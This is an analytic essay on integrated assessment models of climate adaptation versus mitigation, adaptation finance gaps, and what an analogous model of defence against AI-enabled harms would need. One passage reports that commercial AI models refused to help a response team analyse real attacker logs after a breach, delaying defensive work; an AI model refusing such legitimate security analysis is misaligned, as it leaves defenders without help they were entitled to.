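Whether it is better to adapt or to cut emissions depends partly on what each costs and how much damage each avoids. Economists study this with integrated assessment models, which represent the economy and the climate in one set of equations. Most early models had no separate setting for adaptation, so they couldn't compare it with cutting emissions. The later models that do have one help show what the best mix depends on, but they are much less reliable as a guide to how much to spend.

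### Substitutes and complements

Economists classify two policies as substitutes or complements by what happens to one when the other gets cheaper. Suppose the price of solar power falls. Mitigation and adaptation are substitutes if the best plan then has more emissions cuts and fewer sea walls, and complements if it has more of both. In ordinary speech, calling two policies complements means only that it makes sense to use both.

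*Can adaptation and mitigation be complements?* (Ingham, Ma and Ulph, 2013) examines a range of economic models. It finds that using both is usually best and that worse expected damage should raise spending on both, so they are complements in the ordinary sense. In the technical sense they are generally substitutes, except when the cost of adapting depends on how much mitigation there is. That exception may be the normal case for AI, though it is a special case for climate.

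Some of the disagreement in the literature is only about what "complements" means. Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2013), in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, use the word in its ordinary sense. They call mitigation and adaptation complements because being able to adapt makes climate policy cheaper without justifying a delay in cutting emissions. Yohe and Strzepek (2007), in *Adaptation and mitigation as complementary tools*, come closer to the technical sense. They studied flood risk on the Brahmaputra and Ganges rivers and found that mitigation makes adaptation better at keeping floods within tolerable limits if the climate changes smoothly, but may make adaptation less productive for some periods if the change is uneven.

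Substitutes can still belong in the same plan. Insulation and an efficient boiler are substitutes because each reduces what the other can save, but a sensible household may buy both.

### The AD-DICE equations

DICE, a model by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates the economic loss at each level of warming, assuming that people have adapted as well as they can. De Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009), in *AD-DICE*, split that loss into the damage people suffer and the money they spend on avoiding damage. Their version treats the level of adaptation as a choice on a scale from 0 to 1.

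The model has three main equations for this. T is warming in degrees Celsius since 1900, P is the share of damage that adaptation prevents, and ^ marks a power. The damage and the cost are shares of world output.

- Gross damage, if nobody adapts: G = 0.0012T + 0.0023T^2.32
- Residual damage: R = G × (1 − P)
- Cost of protection: C = 0.115P^3.6

People use the cheapest protective measures first, so each extra step of protection costs more than the last. The total cost is proportional to the share of damage prevented, raised to the power of 3.6. Preventing the first 15 percent of damage costs about 0.01 percent of output, while preventing all of it would cost 11.5 percent.

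To find the best level of protection, take the warming as given and make R + C as small as possible. A small increase in P avoids damage at the rate G. It adds cost at the rate 3.6 × 0.115 × P^2.6, which is 0.414P^2.6. More protection pays for itself until the two rates are equal:

0.414P^2.6 = G, so P = (G / 0.414)^(1/2.6)

The table applies this formula to the paper's parameters. The figures do not appear in the paper. They include decimals so that readers can follow the arithmetic, but the underlying data are far less precise.

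| Warming | Gross damage | Best P | Adaptation cost | Residual damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.77% | 0.22 | 0.05% | 0.60% | 0.65% |
| 2.3°C | 1.86% | 0.30 | 0.16% | 1.30% | 1.46% |
| 3°C | 3.30% | 0.38 | 0.35% | 2.05% | 2.40% |
| 4°C | 6.21% | 0.48 | 0.83% | 3.22% | 4.05% |

As warming increases from 2.3°C to 4°C, the best level of protection rises from 30 to 48 percent, and spending on it rises about fivefold. The damage that remains after protection still more than doubles, because gross damage grows faster than protection does. Even a society that always adapts perfectly is therefore worse off with each extra degree.

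At the best level of spending, adaptation avoids damage worth 3.6 times its cost, whatever the warming, because of the exponent in the cost equation. That ratio is an average, and the last dollar spent only breaks even, so a high average return does not show that a government should spend more on adaptation.

*How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (De Bruin and Dellink, 2009) found that large over-investment in adaptation can be very harmful, because the marginal cost rises steeply. In the same equations, the total cost at 2.3°C is 1.86 percent of output with no adaptation and 1.46 percent with the best level. Providing half the best level of protection raises the cost only to 1.60 percent, but providing double raises it to about 2.6 percent, which is worse than not adapting at all. These figures assume that every measure works as intended, so over-investment is a separate problem from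 adaptation that backfires.

### The best mix over time

In the paper's own runs, the best level of protection varies between 0.09 and 0.45 and averages 0.33. The 4°C row in the table lies just outside that range. De Bruin and colleagues found that using both mitigation and adaptation gave the highest welfare, followed by adaptation alone, mitigation alone, and neither.

The ranking of adaptation alone above mitigation alone, which opponents of emissions cuts could quote, depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. AD-DICE starts at 3 percent a year. At a constant 3 percent, a loss of wellbeing a century from now counts for about a twentieth of the same loss today. Most of the benefit of mitigation comes late, so a higher rate favours adaptation over mitigation. The OECD applied the same method to the world and its regions in *Economic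 Aspects of Adaptation to Climate Change* and also concluded that the comparison depends crucially on the discount rate and the level of future damage.

In the AD-DICE model, adaptation prevents more damage than mitigation for roughly the first century, and mitigation prevents more after that. The AD-DICE paper puts the switch at 2140 in its results but at 2100 in its conclusions. Emissions cuts bring few of their benefits in the first 60 years because the carbon cycle and the climate respond slowly. In its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the IPCC likewise expected the benefits of mitigation to be hardly noticeable until about the middle of this century, while those of adaptation could be immediate.

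The best policy in both AD-DICE and another model, AD-WITCH, includes emissions cuts from the start rather than adaptation now and cuts later, because the benefits of cutting emissions arrive late. Using AD-WITCH, Bosello and colleagues found that the best plan begins with investment in mitigation and adds large adaptation spending a few decades later. The AD-DICE results seem to show the opposite order because their dates refer to when the benefits arrive, while the AD-WITCH dates refer to when the money is spent. AD-WITCH also had to meet a fixed limit on greenhouse gas concentrations, which forces emissions down.

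De Bruin and colleagues warn that governments that look only at the near future may spend too much on adaptation and too little on mitigation. This can happen even if sea walls give nobody a false sense of security, because the people who pay for emissions cuts are mostly not the people who benefit from them.

The OECD found that good mitigation and good adaptation each matter most when the other is inadequate. De Bruin and Dellink estimate that the cost of limits on adaptation may double if governments do not adjust their mitigation to account for them.

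### Two convenient assumptions

AD-DICE treats decisions about mitigation and adaptation as separable. Cutting emissions affects adaptation only by changing the temperature. The best level of protection, P, depends on gross damage, which depends on the temperature, but not on how the world reached that temperature or what it spent getting there. A planner can therefore work out the best adaptation for every temperature first, and then weigh the cost of emissions cuts against the remaining damage and protection costs.

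Separability also explains why AD-DICE recommends almost exactly the same emissions cuts as DICE. The original model already assumed good adaptation, and AD-DICE only made that assumption explicit. De Bruin and colleagues tentatively conclude that the older models' advice on mitigation need not be rejected just because adaptation was hidden in the damage figures. But Cai, Brock and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport*, found that leaving adaptation out altogether makes the best carbon tax look significantly higher than it is.

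AD-DICE also assumes that the costs and benefits of adaptation fall within the same decade. This is realistic for sunblock, air conditioning or a change of crop, but not for sea walls and early warning systems, as de Bruin and colleagues acknowledge. If adaptation repays more than its cost within the decade, it never takes money away from mitigation. The model therefore excludes crowding out in the budget by assumption, so its results are not evidence that crowding out doesn't occur.

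### AD-MERGE 2.0

A more recent model, from a team that includes de Bruin, relaxes the second assumption. *AD-MERGE 2.0* (Amirmoeini, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reactive and proactive adaptation in 15 regions of the world. Reactive adaptation is spending that helps only in the period when people pay for it, such as running an air conditioner. Proactive adaptation is investment that protects people for decades and gradually wears out, such as a sea wall. Each can partly replace the other.

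Some scenarios have no adaptation, and others have the best possible adaptation. The last column is the sum of climate damage and adaptation costs in 2100. It excludes the cost of cutting emissions, so it isn't enough on its own to determine which emissions policy is best.

| Emissions policy | Adaptation | Warming by 2100 | Damage plus adaptation cost, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.6°C | about 10% |
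| Current policies | None | 2.3°C | about 6.0% |
| Current policies | Best possible | 2.4°C | under 2% |
| Announced pledges | None | 2.0°C | 5.2% |
| Announced pledges | Best possible | 2.0°C | under 2% |

The benefits of adaptation are about three times its costs, close to the ratio implied by the AD-DICE equations. Climate costs vary widely around the average by region. Without any policy, they reach roughly a fifth of GDP in Africa and in the poorer parts of Asia. Even with announced pledges and perfect adaptation, residual damage in Africa and India is more than 3 percent of GDP.

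With current policies, adding adaptation makes the world slightly warmer, because emissions fall nearly two decades later than they would otherwise. Amirmoeini and colleagues call this a clear crowd-out effect. They explain it partly by adaptation using resources that could have gone to mitigation, and partly by adaptation reducing the damage from each ton of emissions, which makes avoiding a ton less valuable. The second explanation differs from the complacency Gore feared, because the model's planner knows all the costs and decides that less mitigation is needed. The effect can't appear in the pledges scenarios, because the modellers fixed those emissions in advance.

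A difference of 0.1°C is small compared with the reduction in damage. The researchers warn against using the result to justify postponing emissions cuts, because it assumes far better adaptation than any government has managed.

One of the journal's referees thought that this caveat did not go far enough and asked, in *Referee #2's comments*, for a check against what western Europe already spends on adaptation, which a 2025 study reports as a share of GDP. A key parameter in the model, which helps set how much protection a given amount of spending buys, is 2,000 for western Europe and ranges from 4 to 4,000 across regions. The referee also objected that the model predicts the largest gains from adaptation in regions where the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has found a widening gap between needs and action. The referee wrote that it might be more honest to leave adaptation out altogether.

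The modellers replied that the European figures cover wildfires, heatwaves and other extreme weather, which their model doesn't include, so a mismatch would not be informative. They compared their estimates with UNEP's instead. For five developing regions in 2035, their adaptation costs total $120 billion a year, compared with about $310 billion in UNEP's modelling, although the regions don't match exactly. They attributed the gap to impacts their model leaves out, such as those on farming and infrastructure, and pointed out that the two sets of estimates rank the regions similarly.

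They are right that the European comparison would not be like for like. But UNEP's costs also come from models, so matching them wouldn't show that the new model describes what people do. In their reply, they also concede that the model leaves out extreme weather and farming, which are much of what governments are trying to adapt to. Its estimate that perfect adaptation brings costs below 2 percent of GDP covers only six kinds of impact.

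### Thin data, perfect foresight and catastrophe

The damage functions in these models are based on data that are "severely limited or decades-old", or both, according to *Developing data-driven damage and adaptation functions for Integrated Assessment Models* (2026), the source of AD-MERGE's new estimates. Newer functions tend to estimate more damage for the same warming.

Data on adaptation are thinner still. De Bruin and colleagues had to fix their cost curve at a single point, 2.3°C of warming, where they required P to be between 0.3 and 0.8, based on earlier studies. Their parameters give 0.30 there, the bottom of the range, which suggests that the lower limit may have determined the answer as much as the fit to DICE did.

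The formula also shows how much an error in the damage figure would matter. If gross damage at 2.3°C were twice as large, the best level of protection would rise by about a third, from 0.30 to about 0.40, and residual damage would rise from 1.3 to about 2.3 percent of output. The extra protection would not prevent most of the additional damage.

Another problem is that the cost of protection in AD-DICE does not depend on the temperature. Preventing 30 percent of the damage costs 0.16 percent of output whether the world has warmed by 2°C or by 6°C. Holdren argued that adaptation costs more and achieves less as climate change gets larger. If he is right, the best level of protection could stop rising beyond some temperature, and the 4°C row of the table above is too optimistic.

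Perfect foresight is another generous assumption. AD-MERGE solves for every period at once, with no uncertainty about future damage or what each measure will achieve. A real port authority has to choose the height of a wall that will stand for 80 years without knowing how far the sea will rise. It may build too low and lose the port, or too high and waste money, and the model's results leave out both losses.

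The harshest criticism concerns how DICE treats catastrophe. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021) points out that a recent version of the model puts the damage from 6°C of warming at only 7.9 percent of income. Nordhaus justified leaving out tipping points, such as the loss of ice sheets, by citing a 2008 survey led by Timothy Lenton. The paper responds that the survey had warned of several tipping points within this century. It also shows that DICE can't produce an economic collapse however high the damage is set, and argues that governments should stop using the model.

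AD-DICE has the same weakness, since its estimate for 6°C of warming extends a curve far beyond any evidence. At that temperature, its equations give a best protection level of 0.68, meaning that people would adapt away about two-thirds of the damage, which would bring the total cost down to about 8 percent of output. Yet Keen and colleagues cite research in which, at 5.5°C of warming, New York would have 55 days a year of heat and humidity that could kill a healthy person.

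These criticisms are good reasons to distrust the totals, especially at high temperatures, but they weaken the method less. The rule of adding protection until its marginal cost equals the damage avoided works with any damage function. Modellers can also include some kinds of catastrophe. Cai and colleagues added tipping points with uncertain dates, and two regions that may or may not cooperate. Without cooperation, the regions set much lower carbon taxes than a single planner would.

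### What a model for AI would need

An AI version of AD-DICE would need at least four things.

| Ingredient | In climate models | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Damage function | Economic loss at each temperature | Missing |
| Cost curve for defence | Cost of preventing each share of the damage | Missing, apart from a theoretical ceiling for single firms |
| Rate of diffusion | Emissions and the climate's response to them | Partly measured |
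| Cost of prevention | Cost of cutting emissions | Mostly missing |

The damage function is the hardest part to supply for AI. Climate modellers can express most of the hazard as one number, the temperature. AI has no equivalent measure, because the harm from a capability depends on what it is, who has it and how well prepared everyone else is. For example, a model that finds software flaws may do great damage if a criminal gang gets it first, but very little if the software's maintainers get it first.

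Research on defence offers a well-known ceiling on spending, but no curve relating spending to losses avoided. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss on information security, and often much less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to the controls that companies place on AI agents. The reasoning resembles that of AD-DICE, where the best adaptation spending never exceeds 28 percent of gross damage. But the expected loss is unknown, so firms can't convert the 37 percent ceiling into a sum of money. The ceiling also covers only an organisation's own losses, while a hospital's backup systems also protect patients, whose losses don't appear in its accounts.

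The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends combining several layers of protection and compares them with vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which works perfectly alone. This is sensible, but setting a budget requires knowing how much harm each additional layer prevents.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, cites more evidence on diffusion from the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests of hacking ability. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months.

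Commey warns against treating this lag as the time attackers need. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which most people don't have. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain an adequate substitute for a withheld model, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how many attackers would be able to act only if the model were released publicly.

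The main cost of prevention for AI is the lost value of what people would have done with a restricted model, including defending themselves. This makes it difficult even to count the costs of prevention and defence separately.

### When better defences lead to more release

Treating prevention and adaptation as separable is a reasonable approximation for climate because building a sea wall barely affects how fast the sea rises. The approximation fails for AI in two ways.

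Developers may respond to better defences by releasing more. Suppose defences prevent 30 percent of the harm from a capability. If developers then release it more widely and gross harm rises by 43 percent, residual harm returns to its original level (0.70 × 1.43 ≈ 1). If defences prevent half the harm, gross harm would have to double to cancel the benefit. In the AD-DICE formula, the benefit of a little more protection becomes G minus the extra harm, after protection, from the additional release. Counting harm alone, the best level of protection is then lower than a planner would calculate by treating release as fixed.

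Releasing more also gives legitimate users access, so it is not bad in itself. In Commey's model, a private lab weighs its profit against only the share of the harm it bears, so it may release too much when other people bear the rest. It may also release too little, because restricting access protects its subscription income.

No one has measured how strongly developers respond to better defences. Such a measurement would be worth having before governments spend large sums on defence while assuming that developers' behaviour will stay the same.

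Separability also fails because the level of restriction on AI models changes the cost of defence. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's response team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse. According to Commey, the team first tried commercial AI models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. These safeguards, meant to stop attackers, delayed the analysis, which the team finished with a model it ran on its own machines.

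Restrictions that delay only attackers can also make defence more effective, because each repair prevents more damage when defenders have early access. This is the special case in which Ingham and colleagues found that prevention and adaptation could be complements in the technical sense. Restrictions that also delay defenders make defence more expensive.

### Formal models of AI defence and release

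Several researchers have built formal models of parts of this problem, but none of the models below compares spending on restriction with spending on defence across a whole society.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a single firm. The firm's best spending on defence equals the amount of AI it deploys times √(λθ) − 1, where λ is the loss from a breach and θ is the AI's capability. For each unit of AI, the firm should spend one unit on defence if λθ is 4, two if it is 9, and nothing if it is 1 or less. A firm that upgrades to a more capable system therefore has to pay for more defence before it gains any productivity.

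*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds. The defender can pay to discover flaws faster, to repair them faster, or both. Depending on the prices, the defender may do best to buy enough improvement to deter the attack, to buy none, or to buy some and accept some risk of a break-in. Perfect security is therefore not always worth buying, a result similar to that of the climate model AD-DICE, in which full protection is never worth buying.

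*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and others that refine it for particular uses. Weak safety rules that apply only to the refining companies can backfire, because everyone adjusts their effort in response. Rules for both groups avoid this. The paper is about safety rules, not social defences, but it supports the point that a planner can't assume developers' behaviour is fixed.

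*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to prevent an existential catastrophe, even with the low risk estimates attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The model leaves out adaptation, since nobody can adapt to extinction, so it can't be used to decide how to divide money between prevention and defence. The best budget depends heavily on the harm being modelled, ranging from a modest fraction of the expected loss for ordinary security breaches to a large part of the economy for extinction.

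The formal models closest to the question of how to mix prevention and adaptation concern when to release AI systems. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that decides when attackers and defenders get a new AI system, after which the two sides race to exploit or repair software flaws. Attackers have fewer steps to complete. When both sides always had the same system, moving from GPT-4o to the far more capable Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left defenders hardly better off. When defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers were one generation behind, the frequency fell to 0.26. The best head start for defenders in this model was about 168 days.

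The figure of 168 days deserves little weight. The capability estimates came from a panel of five expert personas, all played by one language model. The researchers also assumed that the lab counts defenders' losses in full, which real companies may not do. And they chose a cost of delay from the range where some head start is optimal, so the finding that a head start is worthwhile partly reflects that choice. The general point, that defenders gain from being ahead of attackers but hardly at all from both sides improving together, depends less on the numbers because it follows from the structure of the race.

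Commey uses a model to compare four release policies: controlled access, a head start for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. The head start is best with his illustrative starting values. He then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6 percent of them, the head start in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, comes first in 7.7 percent of combinations with narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with wide ones. The model can't identify the best policy until someone measures the inputs.

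Commey's paper gives a useful formula for whether a head start works. If defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, the chance that a given defender finishes first, with no time limit, is μ / (μ + λ). In one of the paper's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, so the chance is one in nine, however long the developer withholds the model from the public.

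Landolt and colleagues use an industry average of about 63 days for fixing a known software flaw. If attackers had to wait four to seven months for an equivalent open model, defenders would finish first roughly 66 to 77 percent of the time, and between a quarter and a third would be too late. That estimate is probably too hopeful, because well-funded attackers may steal a model or find another route to it sooner, and the 63-day average includes many companies with far better security teams than a small hospital has.

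## Who pays for adaptation

The economic models leave out who pays. Many of the places that most need sea walls and clinics can't afford them, and richer countries have promised much more money than they have delivered.

### How large the gap is

Every year, UNEP compares the need for adaptation money with the supply. In its 2026 report, *Ready? Not*, UNEP estimates that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, as allAfrica (2026) reported. Developed countries provided between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion in public money for adaptation in 2024, which is about a tenth of the 2035 need and only about $1 billion more than the year before.

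UNEP's *Adaptation Gap Report 2025* estimates developing countries' adaptation needs in two ways. The first uses sector models to calculate how much climate change adds to each country's costs for things like coastal defence, roads, farming and health. The second starts from what governments ask for, taking the costs that 97 developing countries had put in their national plans and using a statistical regression to extend them to all 155.

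The 2025 estimates of adaptation costs were $310 billion a year from models and $365 billion a year from national plans, both in 2023 prices. The two figures are close, but the second has a range of $144 billion to $1,032 billion. Costs also depend on the goal, such as keeping flood risk at today's level or preventing all additional damage. UNEP found that the choice of goal affects costs in 2035 far more than the pace of warming before then does.

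The estimates also change with the methods. UNEP's modelled figure was $215 billion in 2023 and $95 billion higher two years later. Inflation explains about $24 billion of the increase, and the later target year explains $9 billion. The remaining $62 billion came from new climate projections and revised models, so the rise doesn't mean adaptation itself became that much more expensive.

UNEP thinks its modelled total is probably too low, because it leaves out wildfires, most wind damage, schools, retrofitting of existing infrastructure and interest on money borrowed to adapt. Air conditioning in buildings could add more than $50 billion a year. The largest omission is private firms' spending to protect their own factories and workers, estimated in the 2026 report at about $260 billion a year, according to Kommersant's *Бизнес заплатит за адаптацию* (2026). Including it would nearly double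 the total.

The supply side is incomplete too. It excludes what developing countries spend on their own adaptation, so the gap measures how far international public finance falls short of total costs, not how much adaptation goes undone. How much developing countries intend to pay is unclear from their national plans, which mark about 5 percent of the costs as domestically funded and 45 percent as dependent on international support, and leave the rest unspecified.

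The gap is much smaller in dollars for the poorest countries. UNEP estimates the combined needs of the least developed countries and small island states at $37 billion a year by one method and $50 billion by the other. In 2022 and 2023 they received a little over $11 billion a year, which was $9 a person in the least developed countries. UNEP concludes that international public money could in theory close this gap completely if donors gave these countries priority. Closing it seems a more useful target than the full $305 billion, much of which is for middle-income countries that can borrow or tax.

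### Promises and results

| Conference | Promise or proposal | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | Double adaptation finance from its 2019 level by 2025, to about $40 billion a year | $28.2–31.7 billion in 2024 |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | At least $300 billion a year by 2035 for all climate action in developing countries | No share reserved for adaptation |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | Triple adaptation finance by 2035 | No agreed starting point |
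| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | Set the adaptation target at $120 billion a year | Left undecided |

Doubling adaptation finance by 2025 required growth of 12 percent a year, but from 2019 to 2023 it grew by 7 percent. In its 2025 report, UNEP expected developed countries to miss the goal. A year later it thought they could still meet it, because development banks had probably lent much more in 2025, according to Global Issues' *'The world is not ready'* (2026). It would be surprising if the countries met it, because reaching $40 billion would take an increase of 26 to 42 percent from the 2024 level in one year, just as donors were cutting aid.

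The $300 billion goal from Baku covers both emissions cuts and adaptation, and governments did not agree how to split it. Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the ‘gap’ in finance for climate adaptation* (2025) describes two UNEP scenarios. If adaptation gets its historical share of 26 percent, it will receive $78 billion in 2035. If governments also keep their other promises and adaptation finance continues to grow, it will receive $166 billion. The goal is also not adjusted for inflation. At 3 percent a year, $300 billion in 2035 will buy what about $210 billion bought in 2023.

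At COP30, developing countries asked for about $120 billion a year in adaptation finance by 2030. They got a call to triple adaptation finance by 2035. Devex's *What moved, what stalled, and what's next after COP30* points out that the call did not specify a baseline or whether the money should be public or private. Tripling the 2024 figure of $28.2 billion gives about $85 billion, while tripling the $40 billion promised in Glasgow gives $120 billion. UNEP uses these two amounts as its range for a successful tripling.

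Even the full $85–120 billion promised would cover only 20 to 29 percent of needs. The promise is in 2035 money, so these percentages compare it with needs of about $420 billion, the figure in Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026). That figure is the estimate of $305 billion in 2024 money, adjusted for inflation of 3 percent a year. Dividing the promise by $305 billion would overstate the share at 28 to 39 percent.

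In Antalya the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, tried to settle what the tripling meant. They objected to "a goal without a baseline, a trajectory and a means of tracking". Hong (2026), writing for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, reports in *Parties clash over adaptation finance re* that developed countries proposed having no text on adaptation finance. The small island states wanted the $120 billion target but conceded that it was less than developing countries needed.

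The conference ended on 22 November, two days late and without an overall political agreement. The Turkish and Australian presidency had proposed an "Antalya pact" that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) mostly blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned moving away from fossil fuels. They write for the same network as Hong and rely partly on unnamed sources. But they also report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance.

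A dispute about prevention blocked a text that also covered adaptation. This looks like the reverse of what Gore feared, but it probably cost adaptation little money, because both accounts describe the finance language as weak. Governments did adopt separate decisions on the Global Goal on Adaptation, national adaptation plans and the Adaptation Fund.

The Adaptation Fund, one of the three funds created at Marrakesh in 2001, had asked for at least $300 million a year. Donors pledged $50.2 million in Antalya, more than half of it from Spain. The United States, the UK, Canada, France, Italy and Australia pledged nothing, as Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations* reported. Other channels are also shrinking. The Global Environment Facility's budget for 2026 to 2030 is 27 percent lower than the one before. Hong reports that some developed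 countries have announced they will halve the contributions they had already signed to give the Green Climate Fund, the largest UN climate fund.

### Why the money doesn't come

Donors get less back from adaptation than from emissions cuts. If Germany pays for a solar farm in India, Germany will be very slightly cooler too, but if it pays for flood defences in Bangladesh, nearly all the benefit stays in Bangladesh. In 2022 and 2023, 57 percent of public climate finance from developed countries was for mitigation and 28 percent for adaptation, with the rest going to projects that served both. This is the split we would expect if donors were self-interested, though they have other reasons for it, including that tons of carbon are easier to count than prevented floods.

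Local benefits ought to make local people willing to pay. Often they are willing and can't. Krishnan, Chockalingam and Johansson (2026), in *Climate adaptation could need $1.2 trillion a year by 2050*, estimated the cost of protecting everybody to the standards of rich countries at 2°C of warming. All three work at the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. They expect that people will be able and willing to pay for about $460 billion of the $1.2 trillion, mostly in rich places, and they sort most of the remainder by what stands in the way:

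| Obstacle | Annual cost of the measures affected |
|---|---|
| People or governments can't afford it | $440 billion |
| Nobody is willing or able to organise it | $210 billion |
| People want it, but it can't attract finance | $40 billion |

Adaptation costs an average of about $130 a person each year, roughly half of an average Bangladeshi household's monthly income. It could take 2 to 3 percent of GDP in India and sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 percent in richer regions.

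The second row covers measures that help a whole community but heavily burden a few people, such as the landowner whose field has to become a flood basin. The third row looks small because Krishnan and colleagues seem to count a project there only if someone wants it and can afford it. A flood wall in a poor city earns no revenue either, but it would already be counted in the first row.

UNEP's analysis shows that little adaptation can be run as a business. About 40 percent of the measures that developing countries have identified as public priorities are public goods, such as flood defences, which protect people whether or not they pay. Another 35 percent are services that governments usually provide, such as treating diseases that spread with warming. Private investors could in theory take on the remaining quarter. UNEP estimates that they might realistically provide 15 to 20 percent of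 the total by 2035, or about $55 billion a year, up from perhaps $5 billion now.

Some governments hope to attract this private money by using public money to absorb part of the risk. UNEP looked at 102 such deals for adaptation and found that each public dollar had brought in about 50 cents of private finance. None of the deals was identifiably for coastal defences, river floods or early warnings.

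Private finance also has to be paid back, so UNEP distinguishes financing adaptation from funding it. A private water company may finance a new reservoir in Kenya, but its Kenyan customers will fund it through their bills. More private investment can therefore narrow the financing gap while leaving the whole cost with the people who suffer the warming. Private finance works when the project makes or saves money, as irrigation often does. Insurers, utilities and public agencies in the Wyre valley in England agreed to pay for flood protection because they expected it to reduce their losses, and their payments allowed the project to borrow.

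Many official figures for adaptation finance count loans as if they were gifts. Debt makes up 58 percent of the public total, and donors report it at face value. Suppose a country borrows $100 million over 24 years at 1.89 percent, the average terms for low-interest climate loans in 2022. It repays about $125 million in equal yearly instalments. If it would otherwise have had to borrow at 5 percent, the loan is worth about as much to it as a $28 million gift, but the full $100 million goes into the statistics. By one calculation that UNEP cites, all international climate finance in 2022 was worth only $35 billion when loans were counted by their value as gifts. In 2023, for the first time since at least 2019, adaptation loans on roughly commercial terms exceeded those on cheap terms. UNEP warns of a trap in which disasters push countries into debt and the debt leaves them less able to prepare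 for the next disaster.

Donors also decide for themselves which projects to report as adaptation. A donor can report a road it would have built anyway as a climate project if it makes the drains slightly larger. The charity CARE examined 112 projects in its 2021 report *Climate Adaptation Finance: Fact or Fiction?* and judged that donors had overstated their adaptation content by 42 percent. CARE campaigns for more adaptation finance, so its judgements are probably strict, but the overall trend is consistent with its finding. Between 2019 and 2023 adaptation finance grew by 7 percent a year and all development aid by 6 percent, which is roughly what would happen if donors labelled a steady share of their aid as adaptation. In Antalya the African Group asked for common rules on what counts as adaptation finance, including how to value loans and avoid counting the same money twice.

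The underlying problem is that those who cause the harm mostly aren't the ones who suffer it. A city that neglects its own sea wall will pay for the damage later, but a donor that neglects someone else's generally won't unless the victims can make a claim against it.

### Loss and damage

Vulnerable countries have tried to establish a claim to compensation for climate damage since 1991, when Vanuatu proposed on behalf of the small island states that rich countries pay into an insurance pool for damage from rising seas. Loss and damage will be greater if rich countries spend less on emissions cuts and adaptation. Apart from any question of justice, making them liable for the damage would give them a practical reason to fund adaptation first, because it would often be cheaper.

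Rich countries have agreed to negotiate over climate harm but have refused to accept liability for it. The Paris Agreement has an article on loss and damage, but the accompanying decision states that the article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". At COP27 in 2022, governments agreed to create a loss and damage fund, to which contributions are voluntary. It collected pledges of less than $800 million in its first years. It started paying for projects under a launch phase called the Barbados Implementation Modalities (IIED, *Putting pledges into practice*), which was agreed in Barbados and opened at COP30. These rules limit each request to $20 million. Nepal asked for that amount after its recent floods, and Carbon Brief calculated that it would cover 0.7 percent of the cost.

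Full liability faces serious objections. A court would have to decide how much of a flood was due to warming, then divide that part among thousands of emitters, many of whom acted before anyone understood the danger. China now emits more than any other country but counts as a developing country in the UN talks. The potential bills are also so large that governments would probably leave a treaty that imposed them.

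In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that a state that breaches its climate obligations may owe full reparation, including compensation, if the breach has a sufficiently direct and certain causal link to the harm. The opinion isn't binding, and the causal link will be hard to prove.

In 2024, Vermont and New York passed laws that charge large fossil fuel companies according to their past emissions and spend the money on adaptation. New York's would raise $75 billion over 25 years. The states don't have to prove that a particular company caused a particular flood, and they can collect the money before a flood happens. Industry groups, other states and the federal government have challenged the laws in court, but their design comes closer to making polluters pay for adaptation than anything in the UN talks.

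### Who funds adaptation to AI

Nobody publishes an AI version of UNEP's report. No one has estimated what hospitals, schools or power companies around the world need to spend to adapt to AI, and no agency tracks the money they receive for it. The largest publicly known commitments give only a rough idea of scale.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK government (2024) | £8.5 million | Grants for research on protecting society from AI risks |
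| ARPA-H, a US health research agency (2024) | more than $50 million | Software to repair security flaws in hospital equipment |
| DARPA, a US defence research agency (2023–25) | $29.5 million | Prizes for AI systems that find and fix software flaws |
| Anthropic (2026) | up to $100 million in credits | Use of Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws |
| OpenAI's foundation (2025) | $25 billion, with no end date | Health and "AI resilience" together |

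The three government programmes add up to less than $100 million, spread over several years. Funders outside the companies spend a similar amount on technical safety research. The UK's Alignment Project started with £15 million in 2025, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered $40 million for technical research that year. The companies don't publish their own safety budgets, which may well be larger.

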